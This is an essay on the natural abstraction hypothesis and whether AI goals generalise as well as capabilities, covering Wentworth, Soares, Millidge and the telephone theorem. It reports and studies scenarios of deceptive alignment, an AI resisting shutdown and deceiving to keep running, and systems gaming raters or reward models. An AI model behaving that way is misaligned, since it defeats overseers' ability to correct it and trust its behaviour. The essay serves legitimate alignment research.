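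A network could also hold the right knowledge in disconnected pieces. Kumar and colleagues (2025) call this possibility the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if it mixes things that should be independent. Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw one picture. Some evolved as people repeatedly selected images they liked, and others learned to draw the same pictures through gradient descent, the standard training method. The pictures were nearly identical, but the evolved networks were much better organised internally. Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks can behave alike even when their representations differ.

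Fractured knowledge would make a network's failures uneven. A network that had learned each half of a face separately, without the symmetry between them, might adapt one half correctly and leave the other unchanged. But the networks in the picture experiments each learned to draw a single picture, which is about as far from varied training as possible. If Huh and colleagues are right that more tasks leave fewer workable representations, varied training should discourage fractured knowledge, though these experiments cannot show whether it does so in large models.

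Stability is the best supported of the three premises, at least for physical regularities and for shifts that people can inspect. The evidence for representation is good for broad categories but much weaker for fine detail and for the effects of actions. The weakest premise is that networks compute their skills from the regularities researchers have in mind. In the orbit and Othello experiments, networks performed almost perfectly on their training tasks while apparently relying on something narrower. Such skills can still carry over, but only as far as the narrower regularity holds, and the argument provides no way to predict that limit.

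## Why goals would carry over to new situations

A system can understand the world well and still pursue the wrong goal, so the claim that goals carry over needs its own argument. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asked whether AI systems might end up with the intended goals even if developers just kept using whatever methods seemed to work. He put the chance at about 10%. He imagined training in two stages, roughly as companies now build language models. First, a network learns to predict large amounts of data about the world. Then people give feedback on its behaviour, and further training adjusts the network to get better feedback, drawing on what it learned in the first stage.

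Suppose a city trains a robot in this way to keep the trees in a park healthy. The robot will pursue the same goal elsewhere if four premises are true:

- Expression: natural abstractions are enough to express the intended goal. "Tree" and "healthy" must be concepts of this kind, or be easy to build from them.
- Formation: the robot's network forms those abstractions.
- Attachment: the feedback makes the robot pursue the health of the trees, and not something else that would earn the same feedback, such as the gardeners' approval.
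- Persistence: the robot keeps that goal in unfamiliar parks, and after it learns things that change its model of the world.

### Why a near miss is unlikely

A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but it would not mark which molecules belonged to a tree. To give it a goal about trees, someone would first have to specify which arrangements of molecules count. This is easier with trained networks, because in several kinds that learned only to predict, a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, so networks that learn to predict will form the concept anyway. The second stage of training then only has to connect the robot's behaviour to that concept.

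The strongest argument for goal generalisation comes from Wentworth, in the discussion that followed his essay. A common worry about training is that a system meant to pursue some goal X will end up pursuing a rough approximation of X. Wentworth argued that this is much less likely if X is a natural abstraction, because most good predictors will then have learned a basically correct version of X. A rough version of "tree", such as "trees with an even number of branches", would take extra machinery that doesn't help with prediction.

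Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception. Wentworth answered that a human has only about 30,000 genes, each with a fairly simple function, which is nowhere near enough to encode a concept of genetic fitness. He was also unsure whether fitness is a natural abstraction at all. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that evolution could not have attached human motives to the concept of genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until quite recently. By contrast, language models learn from human writing what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers begin to shape their behaviour.

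Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, put the argument in terms of learning theory. Examples of what people want are scarce, while observations of the world are plentiful. If the observations have already given the learner the right concepts, it needs fewer examples to find the intended goal. A textbook result gives an idea of how few. If the goal is one of N candidates, and the learner picks any candidate that fits all its examples, then

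m = [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / ε

examples are enough to keep its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 340 examples. But the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the examples. If two candidates coincide throughout training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun, no number of such examples will separate them.

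The argument also doesn't cover deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the goal but only pretends to share it. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* describes a system that pursues a proxy, becomes aware of its situation, and cooperates during training so that it can escape oversight and pursue the proxy later. To imitate an obedient system, it needs an accurate concept of what people want. A reply to Wentworth made this point and added that natural abstractions might make deception more likely, because the goal would first appear in the system's model of the world, where the system could use it without caring about it.

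Estimates of the risk of deceptive alignment differ widely. Wheaton puts it below 1% by default, while Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deception is the default outcome. The natural abstraction hypothesis does little to help choose between these views, because both writers can accept that the system has the right concept.

### Human values and the things people value

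Expression seems a safe assumption for a goal like healthy trees, but a much less safe one for human values, the main subject of *Alignment By Default*. Wentworth separates two claims that he says nearly everyone he spoke to about the essay confused. He is fairly confident that the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, because they vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. Two neighbours can agree about what trees and houses are and still disagree about whether to cut down a tree to build a house.

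In 2020 he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later explained that the 70% was his probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the *things* people value are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He gave no separate figure for values themselves.

If the system had a simple representation of human values, he thought there was a 10–20% chance that feedback would attach its goal to them. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. Using 85% instead only raises the range to 8.5–17%, so most of his pessimism was about whether feedback would attach the goal to human values. But if the 85% figure covers only the things people value, the second calculation leaves out the step from those things to the values themselves.

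Wentworth's reply to Kosoy suggests how to fill this gap. Values only need a short description in terms of the natural abstractions a system already has, even if they aren't a natural abstraction themselves, just as a recipe is short for someone who already knows the ingredients. Whether human values have a description this short is unknown. Nobody has written one, and Wentworth says researchers do not even know what kind of mathematical object it would be.

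His rough test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually tell what someone means from a few examples, without a definition. He thought human values obviously passed. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, thought it depended on what "human values" meant. If it meant what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, Byrnes could look at ten examples and not recognise them. If it meant whatever people mean by the phrase, a system could learn the concept from language, with no need for the natural abstraction hypothesis. But that concept is full of contradictions, and Byrnes would not want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term.

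Byrnes thought 10% was much too high, but he liked the idea of building an AI's motives out of abstract concepts. He suggested more modest motives, such as following human norms or doing what the programmer wants. How easily a goal can be expressed therefore depends partly on which goal the designers choose.

### Do concepts depend on goals?

If learners with different goals formed different concepts, it would be less certain that they shared even the concept of a tree. One objection to Wentworth uses his own example of a gas. Pressure is a useful summary for someone who cares about the gas as a whole, but it seems useless for someone who only wants to predict one molecule's position. *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses many of the same points.

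Wentworth answered that the usual summary is still the best one, even for the single molecule, because chaos soon makes more detailed measurements useless whatever the observer's goal. He accepted that an observer with different senses could have different summaries.

The critic then applied the objection to AI. If a system acquired a goal about tiny molecular patterns during training, its concepts might gradually change to suit that goal, until people no longer understood them. That would threaten persistence as well as expression, because a concept the designers relied on could change after they last checked it.

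Wentworth replied that very different goals often require the same intermediate steps, known as instrumental goals. He compared this to a game in which the players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it makes sense for all of them to collect resources, gather information and build general-purpose tools. An agent in a similar position will learn many abstractions that might be useful, and can learn others when it needs them. Wentworth expects the most dangerous and useful AI systems to have this kind of general intelligence, and to keep track of the general properties of humans because so much on Earth depends on them.

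This is a good reply about how concepts form, because it explains why a capable system would have a concept of a tree or a human whatever it was trying to achieve. But the players in the game share only their preparations, and they may try to do very different things once they learn how to win. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a system's final goal could require extra concepts that were not natural, and doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. A designer could want a system to have a goal of this kind, or a system could acquire one by accident.

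The same participant questioned whether people would be able to understand such a system's concepts. A person who can form any natural abstraction by observing the world may still not be able to understand someone else's. A concept may depend on many others that the person has never needed, much as a definition in advanced mathematics is meaningless without the earlier ones. If so, researchers who tried to list a system's possible goals might leave out the one it had.

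### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research and one of its best-known pessimists, disagree about how closely an AI's concepts will resemble human ones. Yudkowsky had written that AI systems do not build their thoughts from the concepts people use, and are alien "on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tried to trace most of their differences to a single belief, and his best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was right about this, and said that a 99% probability of doom would then be reasonable.

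In the most extreme case where natural abstraction fails, human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's concepts, perhaps because any translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Designers then cannot give the AI human values, or even make it follow instructions as people mean them. If its goals included keeping humans around, it would use its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that fit that concept but needed fewer resources. If natural abstraction works, reasonably short translations exist for most human concepts, and all of these approaches become possible.

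Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the position Wentworth had described. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of an electron. He expected less overlap between human and AI concepts about actions, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example. An AI with no experience of effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods worked on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

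So he largely accepts formation for the physical world but doubts it for the goals that matter most. Values seem reflective in his sense, since much of what people want concerns their own feelings and their control over their own lives. But another participant in the discussion noted that predicting people requires modelling what goes on inside them. A program that predicts exam results needs some concept of what students find difficult, even if the exam isn't difficult for the program. Leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Today's language models can discuss those values at length, so it is hard to believe that they lack the concepts altogether. The boundaries of their concepts could still differ from ours, and a conversation about typical cases might never show it.

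Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning could reliably aim a system at any goal its builders chose, even if the system had a suitable concept. He doubted that it could. Wentworth replied that they probably did not disagree about this, because he did not expect ordinary training to do it either. He hopes, as he explains again in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), that researchers will learn to read an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system's search for plans towards it. Wentworth, the hypothesis's main proponent, therefore does not use it to predict that ordinary training will produce the intended goal. He thinks an AI will probably have the right concept, but that people will have to make that concept its goal.

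### Goals that fit the same feedback

Attachment is difficult because feedback never records the intended goal directly. If gardeners rate the tree robot's work, the ratings depend on what the gardeners notice, what they believe about trees and how tired they are. A system that learned to predict the ratings perfectly would also have learned these influences, and might pursue good ratings instead of healthy trees.

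*Alignment By Default* describes how training could still succeed. Suppose the ratings are so noisy that the network never learns exactly how the gardeners produce them. It already has a concept of healthy trees, which predicts the ratings fairly well, so training may attach the robot's goal to that concept and stop there. The data must be good enough to pick out the right concept, but not so good that modelling the gardeners becomes worthwhile. Wentworth warned that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

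Suppose a learner prefers whichever explanation of the gardeners' yes-or-no ratings takes the fewest bits in total, counting the bits needed to specify a goal and those needed to correct its wrong predictions. Let the intended goal, "healthy trees", match 90% of the ratings, and let a detailed model of the gardeners match 95%. Correcting a goal that matches a fraction q of the ratings takes H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per rating. That is about 0.47 bits for healthy trees and 0.29 for the model of the gardeners, a difference of roughly 0.18. If the model of the gardeners takes 1,000 more bits to specify, the learner would favour the intended goal for about the first 5,500 ratings and the model of the gardeners after that.

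The main objection is that many proxies are natural abstractions too. Predicting human behaviour well requires a concept of what people say they value, and probably several, because different groups say different things. These concepts match human feedback better than actual values do, since the feedback consists of what people say. The network would already have learned them in the first stage of training. If "what the gardeners would approve of" takes only 10 more bits to specify than "healthy trees", the window in the example closes after about 55 ratings.

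Wentworth agreed with this objection and said it was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was true. He said it was basically where his 10–20% estimate had come from. Other natural proxies may be just as available, since smiles, dopamine levels and presses of a reward button could all accompany human wellbeing throughout training. Someone suggested temporarily removing the concepts based on what people say, in case they were easier to find than the concept of values itself, but did not expect this to work.

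The argument against near misses therefore makes it unlikely that the robot will pursue a slightly distorted version of healthy trees, but it doesn't rule out the robot pursuing a clear concept of something else. If the hypothesis is true, this kind of mistake may even be harder to notice, because a system that pursued a natural proxy would behave coherently.

Developers can try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. Wentworth thought this might eventually produce a method that works, but it also selects for systems that *look* as if they are doing what people want. He considered this selection for appearances the most likely way for the approach to fail. It can happen even if no system intends to deceive. A robot that happened to hide dead branches would pass more inspections than one that left them in view, so developers would be more likely to keep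 it.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. He thinks a concept present early in training is more likely to shape the system's motives later. He also notes that simple methods have easily produced fairly good behaviour in language models, including in situations somewhat unlike their training. He argues that people who treat each bizarre failure as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which nothing went wrong. These successes are evidence, but a system that pursued its raters' approval would have produced most of them too.

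### When the model of the world changes

Even if training attaches a system's goal to the right concept, the goal may not stay attached to it. Del Rivo (2024) points out in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world. A machine that tries to maximise the number of paperclips needs a model that includes paperclips. If the model changes and nothing in the new one corresponds to the old concept, the agent faces what researchers call an ontological crisis.

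The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some protection against this. In the late 18th century, many scientists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. An agent with the goal of filling a house with caloric would have had nothing to pursue once physicists concluded that no such fluid existed. An agent with the goal of keeping the house at 20°C could have kept its goal, because the new theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, still includes temperature. A natural abstraction should survive most improvements in a learner's model, since it summarises something that any accurate model has to include. But so should a natural proxy. If the tree robot has learned to pursue the gardeners' approval, better knowledge of the world will leave that goal in place as well.

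If the hypothesis is false, even an ordinary change of situation could stop what an AI learned in training from carrying over. Another thought experiment, from the discussion of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky, imagines an AI that represents everything as quantum fields and learns to predict a philosopher's moral judgements. It might do this by modelling the philosopher, but it could do equally well by predicting the vibrations of the air in one part of the room. The two methods give identical answers in training. After the philosopher leaves, the second method predicts whatever the air is doing instead of the philosopher's judgements. A system whose concepts include "philosopher" is much more likely to learn the first method.

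Unusual cases are a problem even for shared concepts. One commenter on *Alignment By Default* predicted that separately trained networks would disagree about whether logs, saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees count as trees. Such disagreements hardly matter for prediction because these cases are rare, but they matter more for goals because an agent can make rare cases common. A robot trying to maximise the number of trees in a park might fill it with tightly packed seedlings. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, on a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an AI that gains more power than it had in training and discovers that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whatever behaviour developers train for, the resulting drives will almost certainly stop matching human wellbeing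 outside training.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI which optimised the long-term future extremely hard would need almost exactly the right values. He thinks designers should instead build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. This leaves more room for error, since such a system only has to behave safely in the situations it encounters. He suggests that an AI with somewhat strange motives could be reliable enough, just as image classifiers are useful on new photographs even though carefully altered ones can fool them. But he also thinks that strange motives would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

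Human values pose a further complication because people change their minds about what they value. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that how they do so depends on the design of the human mind. If so, an AI could have exactly our present concept of love or humour and still develop it in a direction we would reject. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers little help in predicting this, because it concerns which concepts learners share at a given level of understanding, not how they revise their goals as they learn more.

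Goals also have to carry over from one generation of AI systems to the next. *Alignment By Default* considers how to align one system, or a few, and relies on them to help align their successors. Wentworth feared that small errors would grow with each generation. A system that tried only to look helpful would design a successor that was even better at looking helpful. A system with a basically correct model of human values, and the goal of satisfying them, would avoid this problem, but nobody could be sure which kind they had built. He put the long-term chance of success at perhaps half of his original 10% estimate.

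## Why capabilities might carry over when goals do not

The arguments that capabilities and goals will carry over both start from shared concepts, but one could hold while the other fails. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system's skills carry over but its goal does not. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that advanced AI will fail in this way unless researchers learn how to prevent it. People usually shorten the claim to "capabilities generalise further than alignment".

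### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without any training on its most impressive feats. He calls this change in capability the sharp left turn. The AI would need only the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and would not have to redesign itself.

He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and gives correct answers to moral dilemmas. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes capable far outside its training. It still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to do, but it no longer accepts shutdown and begins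 to deceive people when this helps it to keep running.

Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but few goals give a system a reason to accept shutdown. Soares describes good capabilities as an attractor, a state that systems tend to reach from many starting points. Systems learn the same lessons about how to think and plan from very different training tasks, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. That structure doesn't determine what the system uses these abilities for, and he sees no comparable attractor around the goal its designers prefer. Competence can even undermine a goal that seemed secure, because plans that work in difficult situations have to get around obstacles, and for most plans, a person trying to switch the system off is an obstacle.

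Soares's main analogy is human evolution, which worked through drives such as hunger and sexual desire. Evolution never selected people for rocket engineering, yet they reached the moon. When people became able to understand genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex in order to increase it. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but do not want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

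The analogy with evolution supports the claim about capabilities better than the claim about goals. Selection could only shape people's drives, since nobody yet had the concept of genetic fitness, and people still want food, status and children. Some critics think training a network is more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution, which produced the brain's learning process and its built-in rewards. Evolution also had no intentions, so what counts as a departure from its goal is partly arbitrary. If people someday replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, there would be no fact about whether evolution had succeeded. Soares accepts that human designers have an advantage over natural selection because they can foresee problems and adjust the training, but he did not find the 2022 proposals hopeful.

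His prediction is hard to test in advance. He expects systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, so he does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He admits that current sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that reached certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he does not specify the levels.

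If progress is gradual, developers will be able to try each alignment method on slightly weaker systems before relying on it for stronger ones, which would give them more chances to notice a goal going wrong. But even without a sudden jump, capabilities could still carry over when goals do not.

### Errors that correct themselves

A more concrete argument for the asymmetry compares the feedback that skills and goals receive. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. General competence reduces almost any loss, so developers can make large mistakes and still end up with a capable system. If they want a network to memorise weather data but accidentally train it on Spanish Wikipedia, it will be no use for weather, but it will know more than it did before. Even a system that learns to cheat on its tests may become more resourceful.

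Training is much less likely to produce the intended goal than the intended capabilities. If raters score flattering answers slightly higher than sincere ones, a completely sincere system will have a higher loss than one that flatters whenever that raises its score. Training will then select against the intended goal, even in familiar situations.

After training, a competent system can also find its own errors. Suppose a quirk in the data has taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. Asked for the natural logarithm of 30, which is about 3.40, it answers 2.40. If it checks this by raising e to the power of 2.40, it gets about 11 instead of 30. Or it may use the number to model a suspension bridge and get absurd results. Either way, it has a reason to look for the mistake and stop trusting its habit, whatever its goal.

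Now suppose that developers try to train the model to be nice, but their data also reward it for flattering the raters. It ends up wanting to do things that seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire, but that desire does not cause any errors in its calculations. If the model decides to change, it will be guided by the desires it already has. It might give up making people dependent, but it might also give up being nice, or merge the two desires into something new.

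People treat their own flaws similarly. A rush of adrenaline that helped their ancestors escape tigers can ruin a maths exam, so they try to stay calm. They don't try to stop using condoms, because contraception conflicts with evolution's "goal" but not with their own.

The argument applies to errors about which goal to pursue, and less to errors about how to achieve it. If the tree robot wants healthy trees but thinks yellow leaves are a good sign, it can discover its mistake when the trees die. A robot that wanted only the gardeners' approval would have no such reason to change its goal. A model could also correct its goals if it wanted to have the values its trainers meant to give it, since it could then find out more about what they meant. But the trainers would first have to give it that desire and make it strong enough to outweigh its other desires.

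Developers can correct a system's goals by training it on ratings and carefully chosen examples of good behaviour, just as they can correct its knowledge by training it on other data. But corrections to goals are less reliable. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather. To correct a goal, people have to notice that something is wrong, and they may miss a fault even in hindsight, because what they say they want often differs from what they choose and from what they are later glad to have. These corrections also end when people stop supervising the system, whereas it will keep encountering evidence of its factual errors.

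The experimental evidence for the asymmetry is thin. In CoinRun experiments, both goals and skills failed to generalise, depending on what the researchers changed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of training a model on aligned documents faded as tests moved further from the training data, but this result covers only alignment, not capabilities.

### Judging and doing

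Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite, mainly because it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. Most people don't know how to engineer a plague, but they firmly oppose anyone doing it. If people can pass such preferences on to an AI, the preferences will cover many things the AI cannot yet do.

Part of his evidence comes from reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer and supply the reward for training another model. A reward model can be a very small addition to a language model. In the simplest case, the language model turns an answer into a vector h, and the addition calculates the reward as

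r = w·h + b,

where training sets the list of weights w and the constant b. If h contains 4,096 numbers, the addition has 4,097 adjustable parameters, compared with billions in a large language model. Millidge infers that values are fairly simple for a system that already understands the world. People discuss their values so much that a system can learn them almost for free while it learns about everything else.

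He also compares judging with checking a proof, which is generally much easier than finding one. Similarly, a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but someone who starts with 8,051 has to search for the factors. Children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are good at getting it. A system that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, whereas uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.

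The comparison with proofs works best when there is a fixed standard to check against. But a person judging a complicated plan may not foresee its consequences or be sure what they think of them. Millidge also cited the struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting is harder than understanding, but agents have become far more capable since 2024.

Millidge himself points out that a reward model can have weaknesses, and that a system set up to maximise its score directly may find them. Suppose one in a million possible plans is harmful but mistakenly gets the reward model's highest score. A system that considers 100 random plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these, while a system that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. A reward model that is safe to use with a weak system can therefore be dangerous with a strong one.

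Millidge and Soares also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they compare different things. Millidge mostly compares the ability to judge outcomes with the ability to bring them about. Soares compares a system's abilities with what it pursues, and a system can judge an outcome well without caring about it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* distinguishes judging outcomes from caring about them. It proposes that developers could soon ask a successor to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, whether an outcome was good, and treat the answers as an adequate "human value function". It adds that this would not solve the problem of getting an AI to care about maximising that function.

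Millidge thinks it is trivial to make a system plan towards a given value, but he does not fully understand how to instil values in systems that also act on what past rewards have taught them, without planning. On his argument, an AI will probably understand human preferences about a new situation, but whether those preferences guide its behaviour depends on how well training instils them.

A system that starts out well motivated may not stay that way. A capable AI can change its own situation by inventing technologies and discovering new ways of thinking, which give it options nobody considered during training. Optimists reply that people can stay involved and say what they want each time something new comes up, roughly as they do when they direct an AI one task at a time. That becomes much harder if an AI works alone for long periods and makes discoveries faster than people can understand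 them.

### Two readings of the hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis can support either side of this dispute, depending on what one adds to it.

The natural abstraction hypothesis fits Soares's view because a learner encounters many of the same regularities wherever it goes. The tree robot will find that friction and arithmetic work the same way in every park, so it can keep improving its concepts of them. But it can learn what people value only from people and the things they have made. In a remote forest, the robot could learn a great deal about trees and soil without finding any evidence that its goal was slightly wrong.

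This supports the asymmetry only if the goal was already wrong when supervision ended, or went wrong afterwards. If training had reliably given the robot the goal of keeping the trees healthy, the forest's inability to correct that goal would not matter. Soares's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that feedback usually leaves the goal at least slightly wrong, or too weakly established to survive later changes. Flawed ratings are a reason to believe this, but they come from how people train AI systems and would exist whether or not learners shared concepts.

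Some supporters of the asymmetry add that general competence has a shorter description than human values, so a training process that favours simple solutions will find competence first. The hypothesis weakens this argument, because a learner that already has the right concepts needs less information to identify a goal. If its model of the world contains a million concepts and "what people value" is one of them, about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000) are enough to pick it out, however long it would take to describe from scratch. Training a system to pursue a goal could then cost much less than making it capable. For example, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarise text cost thousands.

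The hypothesis can support Millidge's side because a system that gets better at predicting people should also develop a better concept of what they want. Any goal that refers to that concept should then improve too.

But 20 bits would also be enough to pick out the gardeners' approval, or any other proxy among the model's concepts. An optimist must therefore assume that human values are among the learner's concepts, and that training selects them over every proxy that earns the same feedback. Skills don't require a similar assumption, because a robot that understands friction can use that knowledge whatever its goal.

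## The telephone theorem

Both sides of this dispute can assume that very different learners end up with the same concepts. Wentworth developed mathematics to support that assumption, starting with the information that can reach any kind of learner from far away. One of his earliest results, the telephone theorem, is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. By the end, the words are usually nonsense, but the last player can often still guess how long the original message was.

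Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats the whole physical world as a game of this kind. A toaster warms the air next to it, that air warms the next layer, and so on across the room to a thermometer. The thermometer can only register what every layer in between has passed on.

### Markov chains and Markov blankets

Let M₁ be the original message and M₂, M₃ and so on the versions that later players hear. These variables form a Markov chain if each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it:

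P(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ, ..., M₁) = P(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ).

Someone who knows what the fifth player heard cannot predict the sixth player's version any better by also learning what the second player heard.

The whispers no longer form a chain if the sixth player can go back to the first and ask for the message again. People often recover lost information this way, and some readers of Wentworth's essay thought this limited the theorem. But we can restore the chain by including in each Mₙ everything that still holds the message, such as the first player's memory. If everyone alive forgets an idea and someone later finds it in a library, the library was part of every layer in between.

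In physical systems, Markov blankets take the place of the players. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that once its values are known, neither part gives any more information about the other. Suppose someone closes a box and opens it an hour later. During that hour, the contents interact with the rest of the world only through the walls and through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened, which together make up the blanket.

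Nested blankets form a Markov chain, because any influence from the innermost blanket has to cross all the others on its way out. The blankets can also follow one another in time, as in an isolated box of gas, where each can be the complete state of the molecules at one instant. Starlight crosses a huge number of blankets in nearly empty space on its way to the eye. It seems to arrive directly because each one passes it on almost perfectly.

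### What the theorem states

Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the theorem a precise statement and a full proof in *Natural Abstractions*. It covers any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or have probability densities. The summary of layer n is

fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ),

the full set of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows Mₙ would give to the possible values of M₁. The theorem has two parts:

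- Sufficiency: the summary keeps everything in Mₙ that helps to predict M₁, so P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | fₙ(Mₙ)).
- Convergence: as n grows, fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to a limit, f∞. However small a margin one chooses, the chance that fₙ(Mₙ) differs from f∞ by more than that margin approaches zero.

Sufficiency is true almost by definition. Convergence means that as the observer moves outwards, their beliefs about M₁ eventually settle down.

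The message can change without losing information. If every player swaps "yes" and "no", anyone who knows their place in the line can undo the swaps. Similarly, the air some distance from a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but an observer can correct for a predictable difference. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents, destroy information.

### Why the losses run out

The proof follows the mutual information I(M₁;Mₙ), the number of bits that layer n still carries about the original message.

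1. This number can never rise. Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₁ only through Mₙ, so it cannot contain anything about M₁ that Mₙ lacked. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information cannot be negative. If it is finite at the start, it must therefore approach some limit, which may be zero.
3. The losses must shrink to nothing. A chain that starts with one bit can have at most 100 steps that each lose 0.01 bits or more. Beyond some layer, all the remaining losses put together are smaller than any amount one cares to name.
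4. The loss between layer n and a later layer n+k equals I(M₁;Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), which is what Mₙ would add for someone who already knew Mₙ₊ₖ. The two layers together carry I(M₁;Mₙ) bits, since the later one adds nothing to the earlier one. By the chain rule for mutual information, they also carry I(M₁;Mₙ₊ₖ) + I(M₁;Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ) bits. Subtracting I(M₁;Mₙ₊ₖ) from both gives the loss.
5. When that loss is tiny, someone who knows Mₙ₊ₖ will hardly change their predictions on learning Mₙ. But someone who knows both layers predicts P(M₁ | Mₙ). So P(M₁ | Mₙ) and P(M₁ | Mₙ₊ₖ) must nearly always be close.

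The full proof makes "nearly always" and "close" precise, which gives convergence in probability.

A reader of *The Telephone Theorem* commented that the mathematics is close to tautological, since it essentially says that a finite stock of information cannot keep shrinking by substantial amounts forever. The reader added that the proof was still not trivial. This seems fair. The theorem is correct, and it is very general because it assumes so little about the system.

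### A copied bit and a noisy bit

Suppose each player passes on two independent bits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1. Every player copies the first bit exactly, but noise flips the second with probability 0.1 at every step.

Two flips cancel out, so after k steps the noisy bit matches its original value with probability q = (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2. It still carries 1 − H(q) bits of information about that value, where H(q) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q.

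| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit matches | Information left in it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 |

The copied bit still carries one full bit of information after any number of steps, so a distant observer knows it with certainty but knows almost nothing about the noisy one.

Wentworth calls something like the copied bit a deterministic constraint, meaning a quantity that one can calculate from either of two neighbouring layers with the same result. Lang proved an exact version of the connection in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, for variables with finitely many values. Layer n+1 carries exactly as much information about the original message as layer n if, and only if, there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

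- fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and
- each function keeps everything its own layer contains about the original message.

Deterministic constraints, quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system, are not the only things that can carry information over long distances. The telephone theorem is easy to read as saying that they are. In a passage that *Natural Abstractions* quotes, Wentworth wrote that "all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", and he added that only deterministic constraints can conserve it perfectly.

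### Information that survives without an exact constraint

Now suppose there is only one bit, and each player is more careful than the last. The first copy flips it with probability 1/8, the next with probability 1/16, then 1/32, and so on. The chance that it matches the original is

½ (1 + ¾ × ⅞ × 15/16 × ...),

with one factor for each step. This is 87.5% after one step, 82.8% after two and 80.8% after three, and it levels off at about 78.9%. So about 0.26 bits survive for ever.

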